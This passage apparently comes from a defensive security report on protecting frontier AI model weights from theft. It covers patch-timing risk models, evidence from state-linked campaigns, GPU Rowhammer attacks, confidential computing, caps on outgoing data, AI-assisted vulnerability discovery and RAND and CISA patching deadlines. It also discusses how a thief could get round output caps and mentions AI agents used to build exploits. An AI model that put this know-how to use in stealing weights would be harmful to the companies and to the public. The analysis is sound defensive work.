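The percentages depend heavily on *r*, which nobody knows for an AI company. With the exploit a week ahead of the patch, they become:

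| Patch installed | *r* = 0.0001 | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 21 days | 3.3% | 28.5% | 96.5% |
| After 7 days | 1.7% | 15.5% | 81.4% |
| After 2 days | 1.1% | 10.2% | 66.0% |

At the lowest rate, patching after 7 days instead of 21 halves the risk. At the highest, it cuts the risk by about a sixth, because an attacker that persistent will probably get in anyway.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) uses the same formula and estimates the attack rate from EPSS, the public forecast of exploitation. An EPSS score of 6 per cent over 30 days converts to a rate of about 0.002 a day. Shaffer and Voicu then reduce the score by the share of attacks that the organisation's defences should stop. But EPSS forecasts whether anyone will exploit a flaw anywhere, and they acknowledge that their method only partly converts this into the risk for one organisation.

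### Where the returns diminish

In the first table's last column, each day saved lowers the risk of theft by roughly one percentage point. Real flaws vary more in when attackers start exploiting them. If attackers started exploiting ten of the 12 flaws five days after the patch and the other two 67 days before it, the average would still be seven days before the patch.

| Patch installed | All 12 flaws exploited 7 days early | Same average, uneven timing |
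|---|---|---|
| After 21 days | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| After 7 days | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| After 2 days | 10.2% | 12.9% |
| On the day of release | 8.1% | 12.5% |

With uneven timing, each of the first 14 days saved lowers the risk of theft by 0.9 points, each of the next five by 0.5 points, and each of the last two by less than 0.2 points. Once patching takes five days, making it faster helps only with the two zero-days.

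Exploit dates vary widely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, in which the median time before the exploit was published was 2 days and the mean was 91. A company that puts an average time to exploit into the formula will therefore overestimate how much cutting the last few days from its patching time lowers the risk.

The last days of delay also tend to be the hardest to cut. Going from 21 days to 7 may take only a better maintenance schedule, while going from two days to 16 hours means shortening tests. In the uneven example, saving those 32 hours would lower the yearly risk by about a quarter of a percentage point.

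### Attack rates that change

The formula treats each flaw as a separate chance for attackers, which overstates the risk when several flaws are in the same program. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of 15 flaws in one web framework, each with a 2 per cent chance of exploitation. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is 26 per cent if the flaws are independent, but only 2 per cent if attackers exploit either all of them or none. Counting each machine separately would also overstate the risk, because one flaw on 1,000 identical servers does not give attackers 1,000 independent chances. The model therefore counts the flaw once and treats it as unpatched until the last server has the patch.

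The attack rate also falls as a flaw gets older, according to a curve that Shaffer and Voicu fitted to the time between a flaw's publication and its listing in the KEV catalogue. On their curve, the first week carries 43 per cent of the risk of the first four weeks, compared with 25 per cent at a constant rate, so a day's delay adds more risk early on than it does later. However, they left out 262 flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of publication, so the curve is of little use for estimating the risk from zero-days.

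Attacks on zero-days usually multiply after disclosure. If the attack rate is 0.0001 before the patch is released and 0.001 afterwards, the risk of theft is 22.9 per cent when the patch is installed after 21 days, 8.8 per cent after 7 days and 3.2 per cent after 2 days, so faster patching removes most of the risk. A company with frontier weights may instead face more attacks before disclosure than after, since it is a likely early target.

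Attackers may also attract other attackers by sharing tools. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a growing number of attackers and a defender who must find each flaw and then patch it. In this model, the average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of attackers is lower than both the rate of discovery and the patching team's spare capacity.

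Suppose the crowd grows by 12 per cent a day. One new flaw appears each day, and the team can patch 1.2 flaws a day and discovers hidden ones at a rate of 10 per cent a day. Because discovery is slower than the crowd's growth, a few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time make the average infinite. Doubling the patching rate leaves it infinite. Shifting some effort from patching to discovery, so that the team patches 1.15 flaws a day and discovers hidden ones at a rate of 15 per cent a day, makes the average finite.

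The number of real attackers doesn't grow forever, and the average stays finite in a second version of the model, where attackers lose interest. But installing patches faster still can't protect a weight host if nobody knows it has the flaw.

The attack rate may depend on the patching policy. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, simulate an attacker who sees the defenders' rule before choosing which exploits to build. In one case, judged against attacks recorded under the old policy, fixing known exploited flaws first beat following a published score by 3.0 per cent of the original losses. Once the attacker adapted, following the score did better by 4.7 per cent. The inputs are synthetic, so the percentages can't be applied directly, but they show that past attacks can be a poor guide to a new policy. Ordinary criminals might respond to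 fast patching by choosing an easier victim. Someone who wants one company's weights is more likely to switch to a zero-day or a bribe. If so, the risk of theft falls by less than the model predicts.

### Intruders who stay, and attacks that need two flaws

Patching a flaw stops new attackers from using it but doesn't remove those already inside. Kutscher reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and that spies stayed far longer. An attacker who gets in the day before the patch is installed can therefore copy the weights weeks after the company has marked the flaw as fixed.

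For the most dangerous flaws, CISA (2026) requires US federal agencies to check whether attackers got in before the patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says the recommended order is to save the contents of the machine's memory and other evidence, then install the patch, both within 24 hours. A restart erases the evidence in memory, so a company that patches within an hour without saving it may never learn that attackers had already got in.

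Many attacks on weights need more than one flaw, which at first sight makes faster patching more valuable. Suppose six of the 12 flaws let attackers into the network, the other six let them take over a weight host, and an attack works only while one of each is open. If each flaw stays open for 28 days, at random times of the year, both kinds are open at once on about 77 days a year. Halving the window to 14 days cuts that to a quarter, or about 19 days, and a 9-day window cuts it to 8.

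An intruder who can stay inside undoes much of this gain. With six host flaws a year, about two would appear during a typical spy's four-month stay. The intruder could use one in March, keep a foothold after the company patches it, and wait for the next in May. Fast patching of weight hosts still shortens each opportunity, but the company also has to find the intruder.

Flaws that nobody discloses never get a patch to install, so systems stay exposed to them. Suppose attackers hold one such exploit all year and use it at the same rate of 0.001. This adds 365 exposed days and raises the risk to 50.4 per cent with installation after 21 days and 37.7 per cent with installation after 2 days. Faster patching then removes a quarter of the risk, compared with nearly two thirds without the hidden flaw. The hidden flaw's real effect is probably smaller, since attackers use a secret exploit sparingly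 to avoid losing it.

### Evidence from state-linked campaigns

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) comes closest to a test with real attacks. Its database, compiled from more than 500 public reports, covers 352 campaigns run between 2008 and 2020 by 86 groups of skilled, persistent attackers, most of them linked to states. More than half of the campaigns, 190, used no known software flaw and relied mostly on deceptive emails. Of the 162 that did exploit a flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public.

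Di Tizio and colleagues then worked out which versions of five products a company would have had each month under different update policies, and whether each campaign had an exploit for those versions. The products were Microsoft Office, the Java runtime and three Adobe programs, all on Windows. About 70 campaigns targeted them.

| Policy | Updates installed in 12 years | Chance that a campaign succeeds |
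|---|---|---|
| Every update, immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every update, after 1 month | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only after a flaw is published, with 1 month's delay | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every update, after 3 months | 350 | 72–75% |
| Only after a flaw is published, with 3 months' delay | 44 | 74–76% |
| Every update, after 7 months | 337 | 86–88% |
| Only after a flaw is published, with 7 months' delay | 44 | 85–86% |

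Most reports gave only the month of an attack, so when an update and an attack fell in the same month, the lower figure in each range assumes that the update came first, and the upper figure assumes that the attack did. This matters most for immediate updates, because the data don't show whether they prevent far more campaigns than updates a month late or hardly any more.

Taking the lower figures, a company that waited a month to update had 4.9 times the odds of compromise of one that updated immediately, and a company that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen, so they exaggerate differences in risk when the chances are high. Waiting a month raised the probability of compromise from 22 to 58 per cent, a factor of 2.6. Cutting the delay from three months to one lowered the risk by about 14 percentage points,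 and eliminating the remaining month lowered it by another 36. Any diminishing returns from faster updates would set in at delays shorter than a month, where these data can't show them.

Even immediate updates failed to stop at least a fifth of the campaigns. That fits the exposure model, in which faster patching can't reduce the risk from zero-days.

For a company that was going to be a month late anyway, installing only security updates did nearly as well as installing every update, with about an eighth of the work. Paying for early information about unpublished flaws added little. These results support installing every security fix on weight hosts while leaving out new features. But waiting for a flaw to be announced before installing its fix would have delayed the Copy Fail fix by four weeks.

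The study is now mostly a historical record. It assumes that a campaign continues until 2020 once it starts, which raises the estimated risk for slow updaters. It covers office programs used to open email attachments, not Linux servers, and it predates AI tools that build exploits. It also estimates the chance of compromise for a company that attackers have already targeted, not how often they target one, though a frontier AI company can safely assume that some attackers have targeted it.

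Insurance data point the same way but are weaker evidence. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, found that organisations with a target of patching serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to suffer a cyber incident. Only 24 per cent had such a target. The survey question, quoted by Stransky in *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk*, did not ask how quickly they actually patched. Companies with ambitious targets probably do other things well, so faster patching may account for only part of the difference.

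### When the patch itself may fail

The exposure model always favours patching sooner because it ignores faulty patches. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, weighed the two risks against each other. The risk of installing a bad patch falls over time, as other users try it and report problems. The risk of a break-in rises as more attackers learn to exploit the flaw. Beattie and colleagues advise installing the patch when the two curves cross, which is the first day *t* on which:

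*p*_fail(*t*) ≤ *C* × *p*_breach(*t*)

Here *p*_fail(*t*) is the chance that a patch still thought to be good on day *t* is faulty, and *p*_breach(*t*) is the chance of a break-in by day *t* if the company hasn't patched. *C* is the cost of recovering from a break-in divided by the cost of recovering from a bad patch.

"Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime" examined 136 flaws from 1999 to 2001. Of the 112 with patches, 20 had a patch that the vendor later revised or withdrew, and the median time before anyone announced the problem was 17.5 days. Reports of faulty patches levelled off at about 10 and 30 days, so the paper suggested installing patches at one of those points. This recommendation rests on the patch data alone because the paper had no good figures for break-ins. According to a footnote, the advice would work less well if everyone followed it, which is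 the same objection that critics now raise against cooldowns.

The total risk is lowest when one more day of waiting adds as much break-in risk as it removes patch risk. That day is slightly different from the one the paper presents as best, which is where the two curves cross. Suppose the remaining faults are found at a steady rate that matches the 17.5-day median, attackers have an exploit from the first day, *r* is 0.001 and *C* is 1. The curves then cross at about 39 days, but the total risk is lowest at about 50. The choice of *C* matters much more than this difference. If a break-in does five times as much damage as a bad patch, the best wait is about nine days, and above seven times it is zero.

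Stolen weights can't be recovered, so *C* is far above seven for a break-in that ends in theft. Li and Paxson later estimated that 5 per cent of fixes were harmful and that these were typically repaired after a month. If that is a fair comparison, patches have also improved. With those figures, waiting for other people to find a patch's faults stops being worthwhile once a break-in does about 1.2 times as much damage as a bad patch.

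Later economists have refined the approach. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, for example, treat the arrival of patches as shocks to both confidentiality and availability, and derive separate patch timings for desktop computers and networks. All such models depend on how soon exploitation begins. At the 2018 average, a company could wait most of two months at little risk, but when an exploit exists before the patch, every day of waiting carries risk. Once the best wait has fallen to zero, earlier exploitation can't shorten it further.

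AI has further shortened the time attackers need to exploit flaws they learn about from a patch. *CyberBinGym* (2026) examines whether AI agents can build an exploit without the source code by comparing a program before and after its update. It reports that this used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave some protection to users of closed software such as NVIDIA's firmware. Cosandal and colleagues report that in the PaperCut campaign, an attacker with hundreds of AI agents went from recently disclosed flaws to the first successful attack in under four hours. Murphy and Stone conclude that companies with weak security can't simply aim to match today's fastest defenders, because attackers will be faster by the time those companies catch up.

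Beattie and colleagues' curve for the risk that a patch is faulty falls slowly because it depends on other users reporting faults. A company that first installs patches on a few of its own machines, called canaries, can find many of these faults within a day or two.

### A day saved on a public server and on an isolated host

The value of a day saved depends on how likely attackers are to reach the machine and on what they gain from it. An invented comparison shows how these pull in different directions:

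| | Public inference server with weights | Public web server without weights | Isolated weight host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker can reach it on a given day | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Break-ins per day while reachable | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a break-in leads to the weights | 90% | 2% | 90% |
| Expected thefts per exposed day | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |

With these inputs, patching the public inference server one day sooner lowers the risk of theft as much as patching the isolated host ten days sooner. Patching the isolated host one day sooner lowers the risk more than patching the web server four days sooner, so a policy that puts every public machine ahead of every internal one would wrongly put the web server ahead of the isolated host.

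Shaffer and Voicu's method can make a similar mistake, because it counts only break-ins. In an example with synthetic data, it ranks a browser update for office computers first and a Linux kernel patch for servers last. Shaffer and Voicu leave the spread of an attack between machines, and the resulting losses, to future work.

A company can also use these rates to estimate how long to test a patch. Suppose a theft does 100 times as much damage as a harmful patch, 5 per cent of patches are harmful, and the company's tests find about two thirds of the remaining faults each day. If attackers definitely have an exploit, it is best to patch both machines that hold weights immediately and the web server after about a day. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that they have one, the best wait is about two days for the inference server, four for the isolated host and five or six for the web server.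 A company can therefore justify a few days of testing for routine patches on isolated hosts, but not once it learns that attackers are exploiting the flaw.

The least certain input is the 2 per cent chance that an attacker can reach the isolated host. It corresponds to one four-month intrusion about every 17 years, which may be optimistic for a company whose weights several states are trying to steal. The chance jumps to nearly 100 per cent if the security team finds an intruder on the network next to the host, making each exposed day about 50 times as dangerous as before. Patching the isolated host is then more urgent than patching the public inference server, even though the flaw is the same.

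## Protecting the weights when no patch exists

Faster patching doesn't help until a patch exists, and some flaws never get one. An operator may have to protect weights without a patch in four situations.

In the most urgent cases, attackers are already exploiting a zero-day, as they were with PaperCut's print servers in August 2026. The operator may know only which product has the flaw, so it has to isolate that product before anyone can explain the problem. Attackers may also have already got in.

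A disclosed flaw that has no patch yet is easier to contain because the advisory usually names the faulty part, though attackers can read the advisory too. When CERT/CC warned about SGLang's weight transfers, no patch existed, but it could tell operators what to restrict.

Equipment that its maker no longer supports will never get a patch. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of secret exploits, calls flaws in abandoned code "immortal". It also describes flaws that developers removed by accident while rewriting a program, but that attackers can still exploit in older versions. Replacing unsupported equipment is the only cure, and temporary protection may have to last for months until then.

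The fourth situation is a flaw in the hardware itself, which software can only make harder to exploit.

### A flaw in accelerator memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row repeatedly, which can make charge leak into the neighbouring rows and flip their bits. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that the attack also works on GPU memory. NVIDIA advised customers to make sure error correction was on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

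Error correction repairs one flipped bit and detects a second. It stopped GPUHammer and also GPUBreach, an attack from early 2026 in which the same University of Toronto team gained root access to the host. EGI (2026), a federation of European computing centres, explained that GPUBreach can corrupt the tables that record which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. One user might then read another's data, and an attacker who also exploits flaws in the driver can take over the whole server.

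In August 2026 the team's next attack, GPUThor, got past error correction on four NVIDIA workstation cards (The Next Web, *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*). OSG (2026), an American consortium that pools computers for research, warned its members that a new driver would not fully solve the problem. It told them to check that error correction was on and that each server limited which parts of its memory the GPU could reach. They were to start with shared GPUs, because the attacker has to run code on the GPU.

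*GPUThor* (Root, 2026) calls the attack only "partially effective". The attacks also target GDDR6 memory, while frontier models mostly run on accelerators that use HBM. The danger to a frontier cluster is therefore unproven, and a company can avoid most of it by never letting outside code run on an accelerator that holds weights.

### From switching off a feature to shutting down

Switching off the faulty feature is usually the fastest response, since a settings change can reach a whole fleet in minutes. Ubuntu did this for Copy Fail. This approach works only if the company knows which feature is faulty and can manage without it. Engineers can prepare by listing the optional features of each program on a weight host and turning off those that nobody uses.

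If the feature has to stay on, the company may be able to block the traffic that exploits it. Working out what that traffic looks like and writing a filter that still lets ordinary requests through can take hours or days.

The company can also restrict outside access by taking the system off the internet or limiting it to a few known customers. For an inference service, that means turning away some or all customers. Neither step stops an intruder who is already on the internal network.

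Moving the weights to safer machines takes longer than copying the data. A terabyte crosses a ten-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes, but the company also needs a destination without the same flaw. At SL3, RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. The transfer also puts the weights on the network when an intruder may be watching it, and the company must delete the old copy afterward.

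Shutting the machines down takes only minutes once ordered. It comes last because it stops the service, and few people have the authority to order it, so the decision can take longer than any other step. A company can decide in advance who on duty may give the order. If attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives them control of the process holding the weights, and nobody knows what to switch off or block, it makes sense to skip the other steps and shut down. Weights on disk stay encrypted after the shutdown as long as the keys are stored elsewhere.

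### Filters written by a language model

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up the second response with *REFN*, a system that trains a small language model to write network filters. When a flaw becomes public, software agents collect a description of it and recordings of both attack traffic and harmless traffic. The model proposes a filter, and the system tests it on both sets of recordings. The system rewards the model for blocking attacks and penalizes it for blocking harmless traffic, and the model keeps trying until the filter works. The filter then goes to a gateway, a device that all traffic to the vulnerable machines passes through.

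Yu and colleagues tested REFN on 22 families of known exploits, with harmless traffic from 65 types of device. They compared it with ten security workers, who patched devices and wrote filters by hand, and with nine patch-management products.

| Method | Average time to a fix | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual patching | 5 days 10 hours | 82% |
| Patch-management software | 4 days 22 hours | 91% |
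| Filters written by hand | 3 days 7 hours | 89% |
| REFN | 3 hours 39 minutes | 7% |

Both kinds of patching therefore took at least 4 days 22 hours on average. They missed so many attacks partly because some devices couldn't be patched and others needed somebody to plug in a cable. REFN blocked 0.3 per cent of harmless traffic. Installing one of its filters interrupted a device for about a second, compared with several minutes for a patch.

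REFN would probably do worse against a new flaw than it did in testing, because Yu and colleagues evaluated it with the same collection of exploits they had built for its training. The collection includes famous old cases such as WannaCry, which were probably in the training data of the larger models that supplied example filters. Missing background information caused 44 per cent of REFN's failures, and missing traffic recordings caused another 25 per cent. Such information and recordings are scarce on the first day of a zero-day attack. Encrypted traffic caused 19 per cent of the failures.

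The devices were office and embedded equipment, not an AI cluster. On a weight host, a filter could help protect an inference server from malicious requests if the gateway can decrypt them. It would seldom stop a flaw like Copy Fail, which an attacker exploits from an account on the machine. Yu and colleagues intend REFN to protect systems until a patch arrives, not to replace patching.

### Limits that hold after a break-in

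All of these responses depend on somebody knowing about the flaw. Other protections have to work against a flaw that only the attacker knows.

One way to protect the weights when no patch exists is to limit the ways of reaching them. At SL3, RAND bars even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. They use approved interfaces, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. An interface that looks harmless can still leak everything. If a function returns any single weight on request, an attacker can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. At SL4, every outside connection has to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs, which leaves an attacker much less code to exploit. Many popular debugging and interpretability tools would break these rules because they need full access to the weights.

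RAND also recommends independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail completely. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because stronger attackers have more zero-days.

Independence between layers matters more than the number of layers. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of defeating each layer. The last column adds a 1 per cent chance that one shared weakness, such as a kernel flaw on every machine, defeats every layer at once.

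| Layers | Chance of defeating all, if independent | Chance with a possible shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 4% | 5.0% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.0003% | 1.0% |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for other inputs. Once a company has four layers, looking for weaknesses they share may help more than adding four more. Four checks that all run on the same version of Linux may amount to one layer against an attacker with a Linux zero-day.

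### Confidential computing

Normally, whoever controls a server's operating system can read everything in its memory. Confidential computing uses the chip to isolate part of the memory so that even root can't read it. RAND sets several conditions for using this to protect weights. The protected area must resist physical attacks as well as software ones. The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside it and never leave. Only audited, signed code may run there, and that code must output nothing except the model's answers.

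Under those conditions, an attacker who became root through a flaw like Copy Fail would find only encrypted weights. A flaw in the inference server would still be dangerous, because the server has to run inside the protected area, where the weights are readable. Confidential computing can limit the damage from flaws in the kernel or hypervisor, but the code inside the protected area still needs patches.

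The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, though in 2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production on GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could undermine both protections. Vendors also don't guarantee that their commercial products will resist physical tampering with the chip. And an attacker might combine several approved operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

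Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible remedies for this last problem. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator isolates its own memory and checks the order of its tasks. The other is that an operator could allow only a few large, combined routines and verify that they can't leak data. The second remedy needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

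### A cap on what can leave

A limit on outgoing data works even if every program on the host is compromised. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example with low-bandwidth cables. RAND gives the example of an annual limit of 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, so copying out all the weights would take 20 years instead of a few hours.

However, a thief may not need the full copy. Models often work well with only 4 bits per weight, and many frontier models consist of separate parts ("experts") that don't all run at once, so some of the parts might be useful on their own. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size.

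| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|
| The full model, with 16 bits per weight | 1,000 GB | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version | 250 GB | 5 years |
| A version a tenth of the original size | 100 GB | 2 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 62.5 GB | 15 months |

Stealing the 100 GB version would take 20 years only if the company lowered the cap to 0.5 per cent. Even two years gives the security team time to find the intruder. Spies in Mandiant's cases went undetected for a median of 122 days, in which an attacker limited to the two-year pace could take about 17 GB. The BRICKSTORM intruders typically went undetected for nearly 400 days, in which an attacker could take about 55 GB, more than half of the compressed version.

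RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about caps on data output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. A cap of 50 gigabytes a year allows about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens a second as plain text. That may be enough for a small research team, but a popular service produces far more, which explains part of the dispute.

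To serve many customers, the company would need many capped systems, each with its own copy of the weights. If each system has its own allowance, an attacker who controls 20 of them can take a different part of the model from each and assemble the 100 GB version in about five weeks. RAND's looser arrangement for researchers at SL3 has a similar weakness. Under its suggested quota of 1 GB a month for each of up to 50 accounts, an attacker with all 50 could take 100 GB in two months. The company therefore also has to limit the combined total.

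The draft SL5 standard's limit on data leaving a weight enclave could also make it impractical to train one model at several sites, because any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

### Searching for flaws before attackers find them

Defenders can also look for unknown flaws. At SL4, RAND expects the security team to include top experts who can find important zero-days. At SL5, it wants a team that does nothing but search for flaws relevant to the weights. The searchers examine a program's code or feed the program strange inputs until it crashes, reproduce the problem, and report it to the developers. Until the developers release a fix, an AI company can repair its own copy of open-source software.

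AI has made finding software flaws much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so they could check their own software. By late May they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find in a previous version. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

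Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it says support much of its own infrastructure. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals for Mythos and its other models:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers | 5,087 |
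| Acknowledged by developers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Candidates are suspected vulnerabilities that no one has checked yet, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. "Patched" means that the developers released a fix, but doesn't show how many users installed it.

Only about one reported flaw in eight had a fix. The share was similar in May, when developers had fixed 75 of the 530 high and critical flaws reported. Anthropic explained at the time that most reports were recent, it had probably missed some fixes, and volunteer developers were overloaded. Some developers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The backlog has since grown. In September VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's records and 2,096 more that developers knew about. If the two counts are comparable, developers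 received about 2,800 more reports by early November but released only about 430 more fixes.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds the low number of patches suspicious and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Outsiders can now check the flaws that Anthropic has published, which include some in Linux, the container runtime runc, the hypervisor Firecracker and the encryption library OpenSSL. All of these could matter on a system that hosts weights. But the published flaws don't show whether another model would have found them too.

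Anthropic's list also includes two high-severity memory errors in Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks. A company that installs a filter to protect one vulnerable machine can therefore introduce a new flaw.

Companies can fix flaws in their own code much faster than volunteers can. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used an AI model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. An AI company could do the same for the software on the systems that host its weights. Until it finishes, its list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a thief, so the list also needs strong protection.

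### How long a secret flaw lasts

Whether searching for flaws helps depends on how often defenders find the ones attackers hold. Ablon and Bogart had rare data on more than 200 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws became public or stopped being usable. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of the group's flaws.

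At that rate, a company's own search would rarely have found a flaw that a particular spy was holding. Ablon and Bogart suggest two explanations for the low rate. Software may contain so many flaws that fixing one leaves the attacker plenty of others, or flaws may be so hard to find that two people seldom find the same one. Either way, finding a few flaws a year gives little protection.

These figures come from one group and from before AI tools could search code in bulk. Flaws may stay secret for less time now, especially if attackers and defenders use similar models that notice similar mistakes. VulnCheck found only two entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's records, but those records aren't designed to measure how often several people find the same flaw. A company can improve its odds by removing as much as possible of the code that an attacker could reach on a weight host, then searching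 only the reachable code that remains. Ablon and Bogart also advise defenders to assume that attackers will get in, and to design systems that limit what they can do once inside.

### Do these measures justify slower patching?

A company can reasonably argue that its other defences justify delaying a patch. If an attacker has to defeat several of them, one more day with a known flaw adds less risk, and the company can use the time to test the patch. If outbound data is capped at 50 GB a year, an extra week of exposure lets out at most about 1 GB. A company with a well-isolated training cluster could fairly decide that a faulty driver update is a greater danger that week than the unpatched flaw.

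The opposing argument is that these defences are there for flaws nobody can patch. If a company also relies on them for known flaws, it has fewer left when a zero-day arrives. An intruder who gets in during that extra week may also stay for months and look for a way around the cap. Anthropic recommends shortening testing and installation times, and also using controls that don't depend "on any single patch landing in time".

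A company can most easily justify delaying a patch for a few days when its engineers have tested the exploit against the temporary protection and seen the exploit fail. Strong security in general is a weaker reason, because it doesn't show that anything blocks this particular flaw. RAND treats the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system's security. By that standard, if a known flaw defeats one of the company's four layers, the company falls short of SL4 until it installs the patch.

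## Patching deadlines in standards, law and company policies

A company that decides case by case when to install each patch will often find a reason to delay, such as an unfinished test or a training run that is nearly done. A deadline agreed in advance leaves less room for such exceptions. RAND set patching deadlines for its security levels in 2024, and the US government has since set stricter ones for the most dangerous flaws on its own systems.

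### RAND's deadlines

| Level | Personal devices | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks from release | Two weeks, or a month if the update is difficult or risky |
| SL2 | 7 days for security updates | 21 days for security updates |
| SL3 | 2 days for critical security updates | 7 days for critical security updates |
| SL4 and SL5 | As SL3 | As SL3 |

At SL2 and SL3, the deadlines also cover firmware, and the company has to deny access to any system that misses them. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, so SL2's 21-day deadline still applies to non-critical security updates at SL3, and SL4 and SL5 keep the existing deadlines without adding new ones.

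The deadline can therefore depend on what "critical" means. RAND doesn't define the word in the rule, but elsewhere in the report uses it for flaws with a severity score of 9 or higher. On that reading, a company at SL3 would have 21 days to fix Copy Fail (7.8) on a production server, and the same time to fix the SGLang flaw that lets a stranger collect a model's weights (7.5). A company that adopts RAND's numbers needs its own definition of "critical" for weight hosts, such as any flaw that gives root access or access to the weights.

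The developer also has to decide whether a training cluster is a production system. If it decides the cluster isn't one, no deadline in the table clearly covers the machines that hold its newest model.

RAND offers the SL2 and SL3 numbers as examples and stresses that its benchmarks are for calibration and not a standard. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but differed over the details of SL3. In a later list of controls, RAND asks companies to scan and patch their systems regularly but doesn't specify a number of days.

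The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has no patching control of its own, but it will eventually build on US government baselines. These include FedRAMP High, a set of requirements for cloud services that handle sensitive federal data. RAND's SL4 also calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, so a company aiming for either level has to consider the government's patching deadlines.

### When the clock starts

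RAND counts SL1's two weeks from an update's release, but gives no starting point for SL2 or SL3. For Copy Fail, the choice would have moved a seven-day deadline by almost seven weeks:

| Event that starts the clock | Date in 2026 | Seven-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Fix in the main Linux source | 1 April | 8 April |
| Public disclosure | 29 April | 6 May |
| Listing in CISA's KEV catalogue | 1 May | 8 May |
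| Ubuntu's rescheduled release | 3 May | 10 May |
| Ubuntu's later kernel packages | 19 May | 26 May |

Attackers had a public exploit by 30 April. Only a deadline counted from 1 April would have protected a company before then, and nobody had announced the fix by 1 April. With a deadline counted from 19 May, a company could have left a server open to attack for 26 days and still complied.

A company could instead set two deadlines. It would have a short time after disclosure to put temporary protection in place, such as switching off the faulty component. The deadline for patching would be counted from when the first fix it can install becomes available.

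### Deadlines for US agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which combines and updates two earlier directives on internet-facing systems and known exploited flaws. The deadline for each flaw depends on CISA's four questions about exploitation, exposure, automation and the control an attacker gains. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives every combination:

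| In KEV? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Machine not publicly exposed | Machine publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
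| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Exposure can change the deadline by weeks. In the fourth row, an agency has 3 days to patch a publicly reachable machine and 60 days to patch one that isn't. An agency that wrongly records a public machine as internal would therefore set its deadline 57 days too late.

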